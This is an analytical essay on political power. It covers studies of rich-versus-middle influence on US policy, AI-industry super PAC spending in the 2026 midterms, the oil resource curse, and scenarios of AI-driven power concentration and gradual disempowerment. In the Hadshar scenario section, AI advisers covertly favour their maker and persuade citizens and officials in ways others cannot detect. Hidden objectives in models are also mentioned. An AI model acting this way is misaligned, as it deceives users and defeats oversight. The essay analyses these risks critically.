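J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien counted those disagreements in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). Majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, favouring 978 of the changes and opposing 616. On the other 185, the two groups' support differed by an average of only 10.9 percentage points. The rich got the outcome they preferred on about 98 of these (53 per cent) and the middle on about 87 (47 per cent).

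These 185 questions are too few to establish that the two groups have equal influence, although many people took the result to mean that. Even if every question is treated as independent, the figures are compatible with the rich winning anywhere from 46 to 60 per cent of such disputes in the long run. Counting wins also treats the groups as disagreeing when 51 per cent of one and 49 per cent of the other support a proposal. Most proposals fail whatever anyone thinks, so a group that opposes a change will often "win" without doing anything.

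Bashir (2015) challenged the statistics more directly. The two groups' opinions are strongly correlated (0.78, according to Gilens and Page), which makes it hard to separate their effects. He used simulations to argue that the test tends to greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens. He also noted that the main model explains only 7.4 per cent of the variation in outcomes. This is a fair reason not to call the country an oligarchy on this evidence, though a model that explains little of the variation can still correctly show which of two groups has more influence.

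Peter Enns made a different objection in 2015. Suppose three policies have the support of 70, 50 and 30 per cent of the rich, and 60, 40 and 20 per cent of people on middle incomes. The groups differ by ten points on each policy but rank the three in the same order, so a government that enacted the most popular policy first would act the same way whichever group it followed. Enns found this pattern even among questions on which the groups' support clearly differed. Policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had followed people on middle incomes and ignored the rich.

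Gilens replied to Enns that "democracy by coincidence" is not enough, because citizens who get their way only while richer people agree with them will stop getting it when the agreement ends. In his analysis, when support among the affluent and the middle differed by at least ten points, outcomes followed the affluent and bore almost no relation to what the middle wanted. Both men can be right, because Enns was asking whether people get roughly the policies they want. Gilens was asking if they have any power to obtain those policies, which is also what Russell's phrase "democratic control" concerns.

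Jeffrey Lax, Justin Phillips and Adam Zelizer (2019) studied 49 votes in the US Senate from 2001 to 2015 and found that party mattered more than income. Democrats voted more often as the poor wanted, while Republicans voted more often as the rich wanted, but only if Republican voters agreed with the rich. In Germany, where campaigns depend much less on private money, Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found that policy between 1980 and 2013 also followed the preferences of the better-off more closely. Campaign money therefore can't be the whole explanation. Politicians may come from the same circles as the affluent, which was Mills's point about schools and clubs.

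None of these studies covers the people Mills wrote about. An American household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012, which is closer to the combined pay of two senior teachers than to the income of a steel company's owner. When Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright (2013) interviewed 83 very wealthy people around Chicago, 35 per cent thought the federal government should spend whatever was necessary to give all children good public schools, compared with 87 per cent of the general public. The surveys also cover only questions that somebody thought to ask, so they miss the issues kept off the political agenda, which Bachrach and Baratz were looking for. They record opinions without examining how people came to hold them, so they do not test Lukes's claim that power can shape what people want.

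### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 were a smaller, more recent case where the rich group was well defined and its wishes were public. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given to super PACs and to associated groups that need not name their donors. The center campaigns for tighter rules on such spending.

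The money went to opposing sides. The network Leading the Future wanted a single, light federal framework that would override stricter state laws, while Public First wanted stronger regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
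| Spending | at least $54 million | over $63 million (its own figure) |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of those, winners | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026), submitted to the Federal Election Commission, reports $50.3 million received between August and December 2025. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers January to March 2026, lists a single contribution of $25 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, attributed equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts $75.1 million in contributions to the lead committee, of which $75 million came from four people: Andreessen, Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna.

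The lead committee's spending is harder to trace than its donations. In those three months it bought no election advertisements and passed $10 million to other committees. Its two affiliates, one focused on Democrats and the other on Republicans, bought most of the advertisements, so anyone who adds the transfers to the advertising counts the same dollars twice. By late November, Citation Needed had found $37.3 million of direct spending across 50 federal races. The press figure of $54 million is probably higher because it includes state races and other activities. Campaign Legal Center alleged in a complaint to the commission that the affiliates had hidden the final recipients of their payments behind shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

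The other network is less transparent about its donors. One of its committees had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), including $15.4 million from Public First Action, which need not disclose its donors. The AI company Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its donations were for education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". This condition restricts Anthropic's money, but the donations may still free other donors' money for campaigns, and outsiders cannot check whether they do. Critics also suspect that Anthropic favours rules that would benefit its business.

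### What did the money buy?

Leading the Future's record of 41 wins in 48 races is weak evidence of its power, because the candidates it supported in the general election were mostly in seats regarded as safe, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). If 40 of the 48 candidates were 98 per cent certain to win and the other eight had an even chance, about 43 would be expected to win without the group's support (40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.5). Safe seats may still have contested primaries, where fewer people vote and advertising may count for more. The two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

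The most expensive primary was in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who had written New York's law on AI, was running for Congress, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. He lost to Micah Lasher in June, and NDTV Profit called the defeat perhaps the network's highest-profile achievement. But Public First had spent almost twice as much, about $15 million, supporting Bores. Lasher had once worked for the retiring congressman, which may have helped him more than either group's spending. The attacks could still have decided the race, since spending on criticism may work better than spending on praise, but a single election isn't enough to tell.

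In South Carolina, the Leading the Future network spent $5.2 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Elon Musk, whose businesses include an AI company, spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

It is unclear how far the strong passions Russell described caused these defeats. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. But Democrats gained across the country, and voters who disliked AI may have had other reasons for choosing them. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

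Much of the advertising avoided the subject of AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online campaigns. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, because he had "fought back against MAGA", while another praised a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior". If donors can help friendly candidates win by appealing to what their districts already like, public opinion about AI need not play a part in the election. This resembles the power Bachrach and Baratz described, which is exercised by keeping an issue out of political debate.

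The winners may not side with their funders. McAdams, who had received about $1.1 million in support, called for "federal guardrails". Byron Donalds, whom the network had supported with over $2 million in his race for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state rules that its funders opposed. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million because so many OpenAI employees objected, but employees can check a donor in this way only while their company needs them.

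Election results are therefore a poor measure of influence over policy, which would show in what Congress does or doesn't do. A donor may gain more by making an incumbent nervous than by electing a new ally. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, thinks members will now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, answered that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", and blocking a bill is easier than passing one. But the same rule obstructs his own side, because a federal framework that overrides state laws would also need those 60 votes. If Congress does nothing, the law that Bores wrote in New York remains in place, even though he lost.

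## An AI scenario in which elections continue

In 2026, the AI industry spent money to influence who would sit in Congress. In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), Rose Hadshar imagines a future in which AI companies would have little reason to care who sits there. She wrote the article for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, and works at Forethought, one of the few research groups that study how AI could concentrate power. She made up the companies in her story and says events could go many other ways. But the story is close to what Russell feared, because the elected government still exists at the end.

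### From 2029 to 2035

In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The system helps design a better one, which helps design a better one still, and progress accelerates. Within months competitors, some of them in China, start doing the same. The US government fears that China will use its industrial strength to overtake the United States, so it consolidates all American AI development in Project Fortress, under a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

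By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the most important decisions about military AI, infrastructure and the redistribution of income. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with another company, Paradox AI. The merged company would control 60 per cent of American compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI systems need). The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would let China overtake the United States and would ruin the economy, and the president's proposal quietly fails. The council's AI systems all run on Apex's designs and subtly favour Apex, in ways that less advanced systems cannot detect. Most citizens have only limited consumer versions of AI. When they ask about the merger, their AI advisers, which usually come from Apex or Paradox,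 argue persuasively that it serves the national interest.

By 2035 the American economy has tripled and other countries have stagnated. The executives of Apex and Paradox could seize the council, but they do not need to, because their systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and determine which information the other members see.

Apex has only three of the nine seats, so it gets its way by preparing the papers. Russell thought British civil servants prevailed over ministers in much the same way.

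In a later 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described a second version that covers the elections themselves. The candidate who offers "the nicest material sops" wins, and people go along with this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people hear and believe. Unlike Russell's subservient voters, who had to believe the newspapers, these voters might see quite clearly what was going on and not mind.

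### Five assumptions

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in such a story does not automatically support the rest, so it is worth considering Hadshar's steps one at a time.

Hadshar's scenario begins with AI systems that take over AI research and greatly speed it up. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that she cites, the combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. AI research is only one of those tasks, so machines could master it much earlier. But the median respondent gave only a 20 per cent chance of explosive progress within two years of machines reaching human level.

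Apex also has to stay ahead. Its lead is only a matter of months, which is worth little unless progress is very fast. Suppose the capability of AI systems doubles every d months and the leader is L months ahead. The leader's systems are then

2^(L/d)

times as capable as the follower's. With a lead of three months, the leader is 1.2 times as capable if doubling takes a year, twice as capable if it takes three months, and 64 times as capable if it takes half a month. (Capability has no agreed unit, so this is only an illustration.) The gap closes again once progress slows or the follower copies the leader's methods. Hadshar accepts that a short burst of progress might let the others catch up. Her story does not explain why China, which was only months behind in 2029, has stagnated by 2035.

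The assumption about tax revenue depends on how much human work AI replaces. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines AI companies with revenues of about $3 trillion a year. If one company earned that much and every dollar were profit, it would owe $630 billion at the present federal rate of 21 per cent, about an eighth of what the federal government now collects. Hadshar thinks automating office work alone might bring in tens of trillions, which would make her assumption much easier to satisfy. Even then, a company gains power from its tax payments only if it can threaten to stop them, and a government can raise the rate or take the company over.

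The merger goes through because the president has no good source of advice that Apex and Paradox do not control. Competition between the two doesn't help, since both want the merger. In Besley and Prat's model of bribed news outlets, one honest outlet was enough to inform every voter. One honest adviser, perhaps a university with its own AI model, might be enough here, but Hadshar assumes that outsiders' models would be too weak to notice the bias, though she treats this as an open question. Researchers have already trained AI systems with hidden objectives, but so far these have been basic and easy to detect. Auditors could search the training data or examine how a model works internally if the company gave them access.

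Hadshar's scenario also depends on voters tolerating rising unemployment, though she does not list this as an assumption. People know whether they have a job, whereas they cannot check a forecast about China until it is too late. In her podcast version, voters are getting rich, which would explain why they stay calm. Generous payments to the unemployed could make the two versions consistent. Voters would also have few chances to object, since they would elect a president only once, in November 2032, between the breakthrough in 2029 and the end of the story in 2035.

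If each of these five assumptions had a 60 per cent chance (an invented figure) of holding once the earlier ones held, the whole scenario would have about an 8 per cent chance (0.6⁵). The chance that power becomes extremely concentrated would be higher, because that could also happen in other ways.

### Power grabs, economic forces and epistemic interference

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reserves the word "extreme" for a severe and enduring loss of power by most people in the world. Orbán's Hungary was nowhere near this. Hadshar thinks some combination of three dynamics could cause such a loss.

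In a power grab, somebody uses AI to seize control of an existing institution. They might stage a military coup with automated forces. A group with far more skilled AI labour than anyone else might also persuade its rivals to give way, or outmanoeuvre them. Hadshar notes that seizing one government would still not give control of every important decision in the world.

Economic forces can make a company or country so rich that it can easily influence institutions or ignore them. Governments may also lose their practical reasons to look after citizens whose work and taxes they no longer need. The most ambitious version is "outgrowing the world", in which one actor becomes richer than everyone else combined and keeps growing faster. Hadshar says this actor would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading.

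In Hadshar's scenario, the United States only just reaches half of world output. It now produces about a quarter, so if its economy tripled while all others stood still, it would produce as much as the rest of the world combined. Tripling in six years means growing by about 20 per cent a year, the top of the range that Amodei thinks AI might sustain. At the same rate, with the rest of the world still not growing, the United States would need another 25 years to reach 99 per cent. Keeping the technology from everyone else for that long would be difficult, and Hadshar calls this route speculative.

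Hadshar uses "epistemic interference" to mean damage to people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. Some of it would be deliberate. For example, a company could use AI to lobby each member of Congress individually, with offers of money and superhuman help with re-election. The damage could also be unintended. An AI adviser might favour its maker because nobody thought carefully about its training, or events might move too fast for people without the best systems to follow. She calls this the least studied of the three dynamics and doubts that it would be enough by itself.

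The experts she consulted disagree about which dynamic matters most, and she worries more about how they combine. Whoever takes over a leading company or government can more easily acquire wealth and control information. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a power grab easier, and confused citizens are less able to resist either. In the story, Apex's central place in the council lets it influence the advice on the merger, and the merger gives it more compute and a larger share of the advice.

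That three things reinforce one another does not by itself mean that they run out of control. Suppose each gain in power produces a further gain k times as large. The gains add up to

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. If k is 0.5, the first gain eventually doubles. If k is 0.9, it grows tenfold, and if k is 1 or more, there is no limit. Montesinos and Orbán both used one form of control to obtain another, and both lost power anyway. Hadshar gives good reasons to think that the links exist, but nobody has measured their strength.

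### Amodei's four tools

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei asks what someone could do with "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for a huge number of very capable AI systems working together. He is most worried about four tools:

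- Fully autonomous weapons. Millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army, and could also suppress dissent by following every citizen around.
- Surveillance. AI could read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so.
- Propaganda. An AI agent that had known someone for years could shape all of that person's opinions.
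- Strategic decision-making. A "virtual Bismarck" could advise a ruler on diplomacy and war, and on how best to use the other three.

Russell did not include surveillance among his instruments of control. A government could use it, without having to change anyone's mind, to prevent what happened in the Hungarian villages, where Orbán's quiet opponents discovered one another. Amodei expects that AI could find pockets of disloyalty as they form, so a government could break them up before they grow.

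He lists the actors he fears in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He calls it "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to include the last group. His company could also benefit from what he proposes for the others. He wants to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and he wants to arm democracies with AI, which Anthropic was supplying to American defence and intelligence agencies. His arguments may still be right, and some of his proposals would cost his company money. He supports higher taxes, possibly on AI companies in particular, and thinks ordinary corporate governance is probably inadequate to control them.

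Hadshar's council would be hard to place in Amodei's ranking, because officials and executives sit on it together. But he says the public should watch the connection between AI companies and the state, and he worries that data-centre spending is already tying their interests together.

### Mann's four sources of power and the missing helpers

In 2026 a member of EuroSafeAI, a group that works on this problem, published a post on the forum LessWrong with the same main title as Hadshar's article, *Extreme power concentration*. The post uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of the sources of power into ideological, economic, military and political. A businessman can turn money into political influence by supporting a politician, but the four kinds of power are often surprisingly separate. A powerful FBI official, for example, may find it hard to become rich or famous.

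Mann's scheme matches the list in Russell's *Power* almost exactly. Mann's ideological power corresponds to what Russell called influence on opinion, economic power to wealth, military power to armaments and political power to civil authority. Russell denied that any of the four was the source of the rest. According to the LessWrong post, political power mostly results from the other three but can also redistribute them, so it is the one most worth defending.

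The post also gives a reason not to dismiss Hadshar's scenario just because its first two assumptions look doubtful. It treats the automation of labour as the main cause of concentrated power, and a runaway lead in AI research as only adding to it. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, rulers need fewer people to cooperate with them, even when several companies or countries have equally good systems.

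The biggest difference from 1924 is that the writers on AI think a ruler could do without most of the people who serve him. The rulers Russell described depended on teachers, printers, officials and troops. He thought machines would free more people to work in propaganda, and that armies would need more people making munitions behind each soldier. He also imagined the state injecting children to make them obedient, which would have given rulers better servants.

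A ruler's helpers can refuse an order or tell somebody about it. Montesinos fell after his bookkeeper took a videotape from his office, and Simicska took his newspapers with him when he turned against Orbán. A ruler whose accounts and newspapers were run by AI would be safer from such leaks and defections. But people still have to build and maintain AI systems, at least until other AI systems can do it, and those people can object, as OpenAI's employees did to Brockman's donation.

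### Comparison with Russell

Neither Hadshar nor the LessWrong post cites Russell, and Amodei does not mention him when discussing the seizure of power or the economy. The post does cite Lukes and Dahl, who asked similar questions about who rules. The resemblance to *Icarus* is no evidence that any of these writers took their ideas from it, since anyone who asks how a few people could control an industrial country is likely to think of weapons, wealth and the news.

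| Subject | Argument of 1924 | Arguments about AI, 2025–26 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Survive, but produce the governments that powerful people want | Survive in Project Fortress, but decide little | Matches |
| Material basis of power | Coal, iron, oil and armaments | Compute, AI workers and drones | Matches, with new materials |
| Rivalry between nations | Makes economic groups foster nationalism | Makes the US government create the council | Matches |
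| Control of opinion | A few newspapers print the same news for everyone | AI advisers and propaganda adapt to each person | Same purpose, new method |
| Helpers | Rulers need more of them | AI replaces them | New |
| Surveillance | Absent | Finds opponents before they organize | New |
| Schools | One of the four instruments | Almost absent | Dropped |
| Questions that rouse strong passions | The public may get its way | No direct equivalent | Dropped |
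| A single world power | Cruel at first, then milder | Possibly a permanent tyranny | Reversed |

The most important omission is Russell's exception for strong passions. The nearest equivalent is Hadshar's remark that voters, civil society and the media will try very hard to keep their power if they can tell what is going on. Russell's exception applied to particular subjects, so an observer could look for it in disputes over those subjects. In an AI scenario, the obvious ones would be jobs and the cost of living.

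### Objections, two of them Russell's

Power may stay distributed. AI may have only modest effects on research and persuasion, or its progress may slow and let competitors catch up. Hadshar adds that more companies may compete at the frontier if developers can get better results by running models for longer, without such expensive training. People who want power may also hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on them. She accepts that all of this is possible, but thinks concentration of power is still likely enough to be very concerning, particularly if change comes too fast for governments to adapt.

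This objection partly concerns who shares the power. Ten equally strong AI companies would compete with each other, but most citizens would have no more say than under one company. Amodei worries about rival autocratic blocs, like those in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, that cannot conquer one another but can each repress their own people. Models that anyone can download would spread power more widely, but according to the LessWrong post, running them at scale still requires chips and data centres from a handful of companies.

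Others argue that concentration could reduce different dangers. A single AI developer would have no competitors to race and so less reason to neglect safety, a single world power would have no other great power to fight, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help them make biological weapons. Russell made the second point himself when he argued that only one world-wide organization could prevent civilized nations from exterminating one another.

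Hadshar answers that regulation, international agreements and technical safeguards can also reduce these dangers, and that the struggle to become the single power could make them worse. Russell could hardly have disagreed about the struggle, since his own route to world government included a war for mastery. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors warned that governments might respond to the fear of AI-aided terrorism by leaving AI to a trusted minority, and so open the way to a lasting totalitarian regime. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, also takes the danger of AI-assisted weapons seriously, but objects to letting a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier. He proposes a well-funded research commons, because without one governments and universities would have to take the companies' word for what their systems can do.

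Rulers who feel secure might repress people less. Hadshar allows that leaders certain to keep power would have no rational motive to ban criticism or torture dissidents, though they might still do it out of spite or fanaticism. Russell hoped for this in 1924. By 1938 he had changed the argument slightly, with other people restraining the rulers. In *Power*, as quoted on the Japanese website *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, he wrote that a world freed from the fear of war "would in time find ways of curbing the ferocity of its rulers."

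AI is a problem for both versions. Russell's victors relax once they feel secure and have no rivals left to beat, but the AI systems working for them need not relax, and might keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after his death. If AI did all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would have little effect, so it is hard to see how the world would curb its rulers. Hadshar also expects that people willing to seize power would often have other bad traits. Secure rulers might still treat their subjects well, and AI might make everybody rich, but the subjects would have no way to insist on either.

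Countermeasures may backfire. Publishing detailed accounts of how a small group could take control may give somebody the idea, and if people suspect one another of planning a takeover, some may try to act first. Stricter government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for executives to seize power but might make it easier for officials. Amodei's proposals carry a similar risk. He compares AI-armed democracies to an immune system, which can attack the body it protects, and he fears that a drone army would have too few "fingers on the button". Hadshar prefers measures that would be of little use to someone seeking power, such as audits that search AI systems for hidden loyalties. For now, she advises most of her readers to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly.

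## Oil states and the fear that AI will make citizens unnecessary

A ruler who could hand most of a country's work to AI would have less need of its people. No government is in that position yet, but some have relied for decades on income from oil, which takes few workers to produce. Political scientists have long asked whether this makes them less democratic. Russell thought raw materials gave power to whoever could use them to fight and manufacture. The research on oil concerns a point he left out, that a government with oil to sell does not have to tax its citizens.

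### Oil and taxes

A rentier state lives on income from a resource such as oil, so it depends little on taxing its citizens. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the modern idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that such a state could grow without taxing anyone, which made it better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation", reversing the American colonists' slogan.

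In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) broke the idea into testable claims. A government with oil money may tax people so lightly that they have little reason to demand a say. It may buy support with jobs and subsidies, or use its wealth to keep independent groups from forming. It may spend more on soldiers and police. Or the country may grow rich without the education and skilled work that, on one theory, lead people to want democracy.

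His data covered 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, each scored yearly from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. He estimated how well a country's fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later, allowing for its earlier score, its income, its mineral exports, the Muslim share of its population and its membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Each extra percentage point of GDP in fuel exports went with a score about 0.035 points lower, so a country as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria would score about 1.5 points lower than one with no fuel exports. Exports of metals and other minerals also went with lower scores, to a similar degree, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Ross's explanation is that farming employs many people and leaves its earnings in private hands, whereas governments capture much of the profit from oil and mines.

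Oil exports hurt democracy most in poor countries. Ross calculated that a country of 20 million people that began to export $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points from its democracy score if its income were $800 per person, but only 0.16 if it were $8,000.

Ross had less success in finding out how oil does its harm. Of his measures of taxes, spending and the military, the share of revenue from personal and corporate taxes explained the most, but it accounted for only about a sixth of oil's effect. Taxes seemed to matter for only a year. Ross also quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the region had provoked revolts but no pressure for democracy. More seriously, Ross acknowledges in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared countries with their own past.

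### Before and after 1980

Countries with oil may differ from the rest in ways that no dataset records, and those differences may explain their politics better than oil does. To address this problem, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with itself over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using figures going back as far as 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they found eight that seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose, 19 that seemed to become more democratic and 26 with no clear pattern. In their main test, which covered 163 countries, more oil was associated with slightly more democracy.

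Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the tests on the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Countries produced almost no oil for most of those two centuries. Before 1918 no country produced as much as $100 of oil per person in a year, and in 1949 only four did. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments seized their assets or forced better contracts on them. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

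The table gives the yearly chance of a transition to democracy. Oil producers here are countries with at least $100 of oil income per person.

| Period | Without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

Over 22 years at the later odds, a dictatorship without oil would have a 56 per cent chance of becoming a democracy, compared with 29 per cent for one with oil.

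Andersen and Ross also found a flaw in comparing each country with its own past. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, which is why Haber and Menaldo saw no oil curse. But states without oil democratized much more, so oil might still have slowed the change in the states that had it.

Their reply is convincing on the timing of the change, but less so on its size and cause. An extra $2,600 or so of oil income per person lowers a country's score by one point out of 100 over five years if the change came in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. The estimate deserves some caution because it depends so much on the choice of date. Andersen and Ross also say they cannot prove that the seizures were the cause, because the records of them are too poor.

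Smith and Waldner think the oil curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Ross's own estimate of the curse had fallen by about 60 per cent when he treated those states separately, though it did not disappear. Smith and Waldner add that a comparison of present-day countries includes the small oil principalities that survived there but leaves out any similar ones that never became countries. When they correct for this, they find no curse. They also note that the oil producers in Latin America became democratic.

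The narrower claim, that oil helps some dictatorships last, has held up better. Ross makes it in a later review, which is summarized in Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. There is much less evidence that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies. This matters for AI because people in established democracies often cite the oil states as a warning about their own future.

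### Norway

Norway's fuel exports came to 13.5 per cent of its GDP in 1995, a larger share than Iran's in 1983, but Norway remained a democracy. It had had a parliament since 1814, and women as well as men could vote in national elections from 1913, decades before companies found the first big oilfield in its waters in 1969. When the oil money arrived, Norway already had opposition parties, unions and newspapers that could question how it was used. Parliament later put the state's oil income into a fund and set a guideline for how much of it governments should spend each year.

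Norway was also fairly rich before it found oil, so we cannot tell from this one case whether its parliament or its prosperity protected it. Oil gave the government a second income, but most Norwegians went on earning wages and paying tax on them, and they could still go on strike. Norway is good evidence that old institutions can survive a windfall, but much weaker evidence of what would happen in a country whose citizens have stopped earning.

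### A ruler with two incomes

Simple arithmetic makes the difference clearer. Let W be the country's total wages, t the tax rate on them and N the ruler's income from anything else, such as oil. The ruler's revenue is

R = tW + N.

Suppose citizens can withhold a share s of their taxes by striking or refusing to pay. The ruler then loses stW, which as a share of revenue is

stW / (tW + N).

In the invented example below, the tax rate is 30 per cent, a protest stops half the wage taxes for a year, and the ruler needs $200 billion a year to pay soldiers and officials. The figures are in billions of dollars.

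| | Ordinary state | Oil state | AI state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Tax on wages | 300 | 300 | 60 |
| Other income | 20 | 300 | 700 |
| Revenue | 320 | 600 | 760 |
| Loss from the protest | 150 | 150 | 30 |
| Share of revenue lost | 47% | 25% | 4% |
| Left to spend | 170 | 450 | 730 |

In the ordinary state, the protest leaves the ruler unable to pay the army, so he has to negotiate. In the oil state, he can wait for the protest to end, but it still costs him $150 billion. If he cares about money, he should be willing to concede almost that much to end it. Citizens can no longer bankrupt him, but they can still bargain. In the AI state, wages have shrunk as well, and the most he would concede is $30 billion. On this reasoning, AI would be worse for citizens than oil has been.

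The model assumes that protesters can't cut off N, but they may be able to. In late 1978 Iran's oil workers went on strike and stopped most of the country's oil exports, and the Shah fled within months. A state that relied on AI would be safer from this kind of disruption only if very few people could shut down its data centres.

It also assumes that doing necessary work gives people power. In several Gulf monarchies, foreigners do most of the work in private companies, but they cannot vote, and the state can deport those who strike. The citizens, whom the economy hardly needs, live well on subsidies and comfortable government jobs. So a ruler may look after people he doesn't need, but these citizens still cannot vote their rulers out.

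### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the oil argument to AI in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments and companies now have a selfish reason to pay for people's schooling, health and safety, because they profit from what people produce. If AI can do the same work for less, governments and companies lose that reason, and the people AI replaces lose the power to make them pay, even if nobody plots against them. Drago and Laine want developers to favour AI that makes workers more productive over AI that replaces them, and want countries to strengthen their democratic institutions while citizens still have leverage. They also want technical protections against AI disasters, so that governments have less excuse to put AI under central control.

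The argument is strongest for spending that rulers undertake only to raise output. Schools may be a partial exception. If Paglayan is right that rulers built them to make children obedient, a ruler with no use for workers might keep the schools and change what they teach. But he would bother only as long as disobedient citizens could harm him.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from the state to the economy and culture. It argues that large social systems serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. Most discussion is about deliberate steering, and the systems' dependence on people is easy to overlook because, as the paper puts it, "we have never seen its absence".

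Their account begins with the economy. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending comes to about 70 per cent. Someone can buy a coffee because she earned money doing work that was useful to somebody else. If AI does that work, her wages disappear, and without a great deal of redistribution she also loses her influence over what companies make. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't. AI can also be copied for the price of the computing power, and employers don't have to pay it a minimum wage or make social security contributions for it. As people see this coming, they stop training for jobs that machines may take, which makes the machines more necessary.

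At first, people might live well on investments or state payments while the economy turns to purposes that have little to do with them, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

A similar argument applies to culture and the state. Ideas that made a whole society unproductive used to put it at a disadvantage, but this limit on such ideas would disappear if machines did the work. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. The economy, culture and the state are supposed to restrain one another, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that money on lobbying and persuasion. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this.

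The paper's description of the incentives is persuasive, and the reason firms would adopt AI is hardly in dispute. The paper is weaker on where the money goes. It establishes that workers would lose their wages, but under present law the money a company saves on wages still goes to a person.

### Would the leaders lose power too?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If they do earn wages, competition from endless copies could push those down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax more than half of anything earned above that. The gains might go to very few people, but some people would still be rich and decide what to buy, including which films and ideas to pay for.

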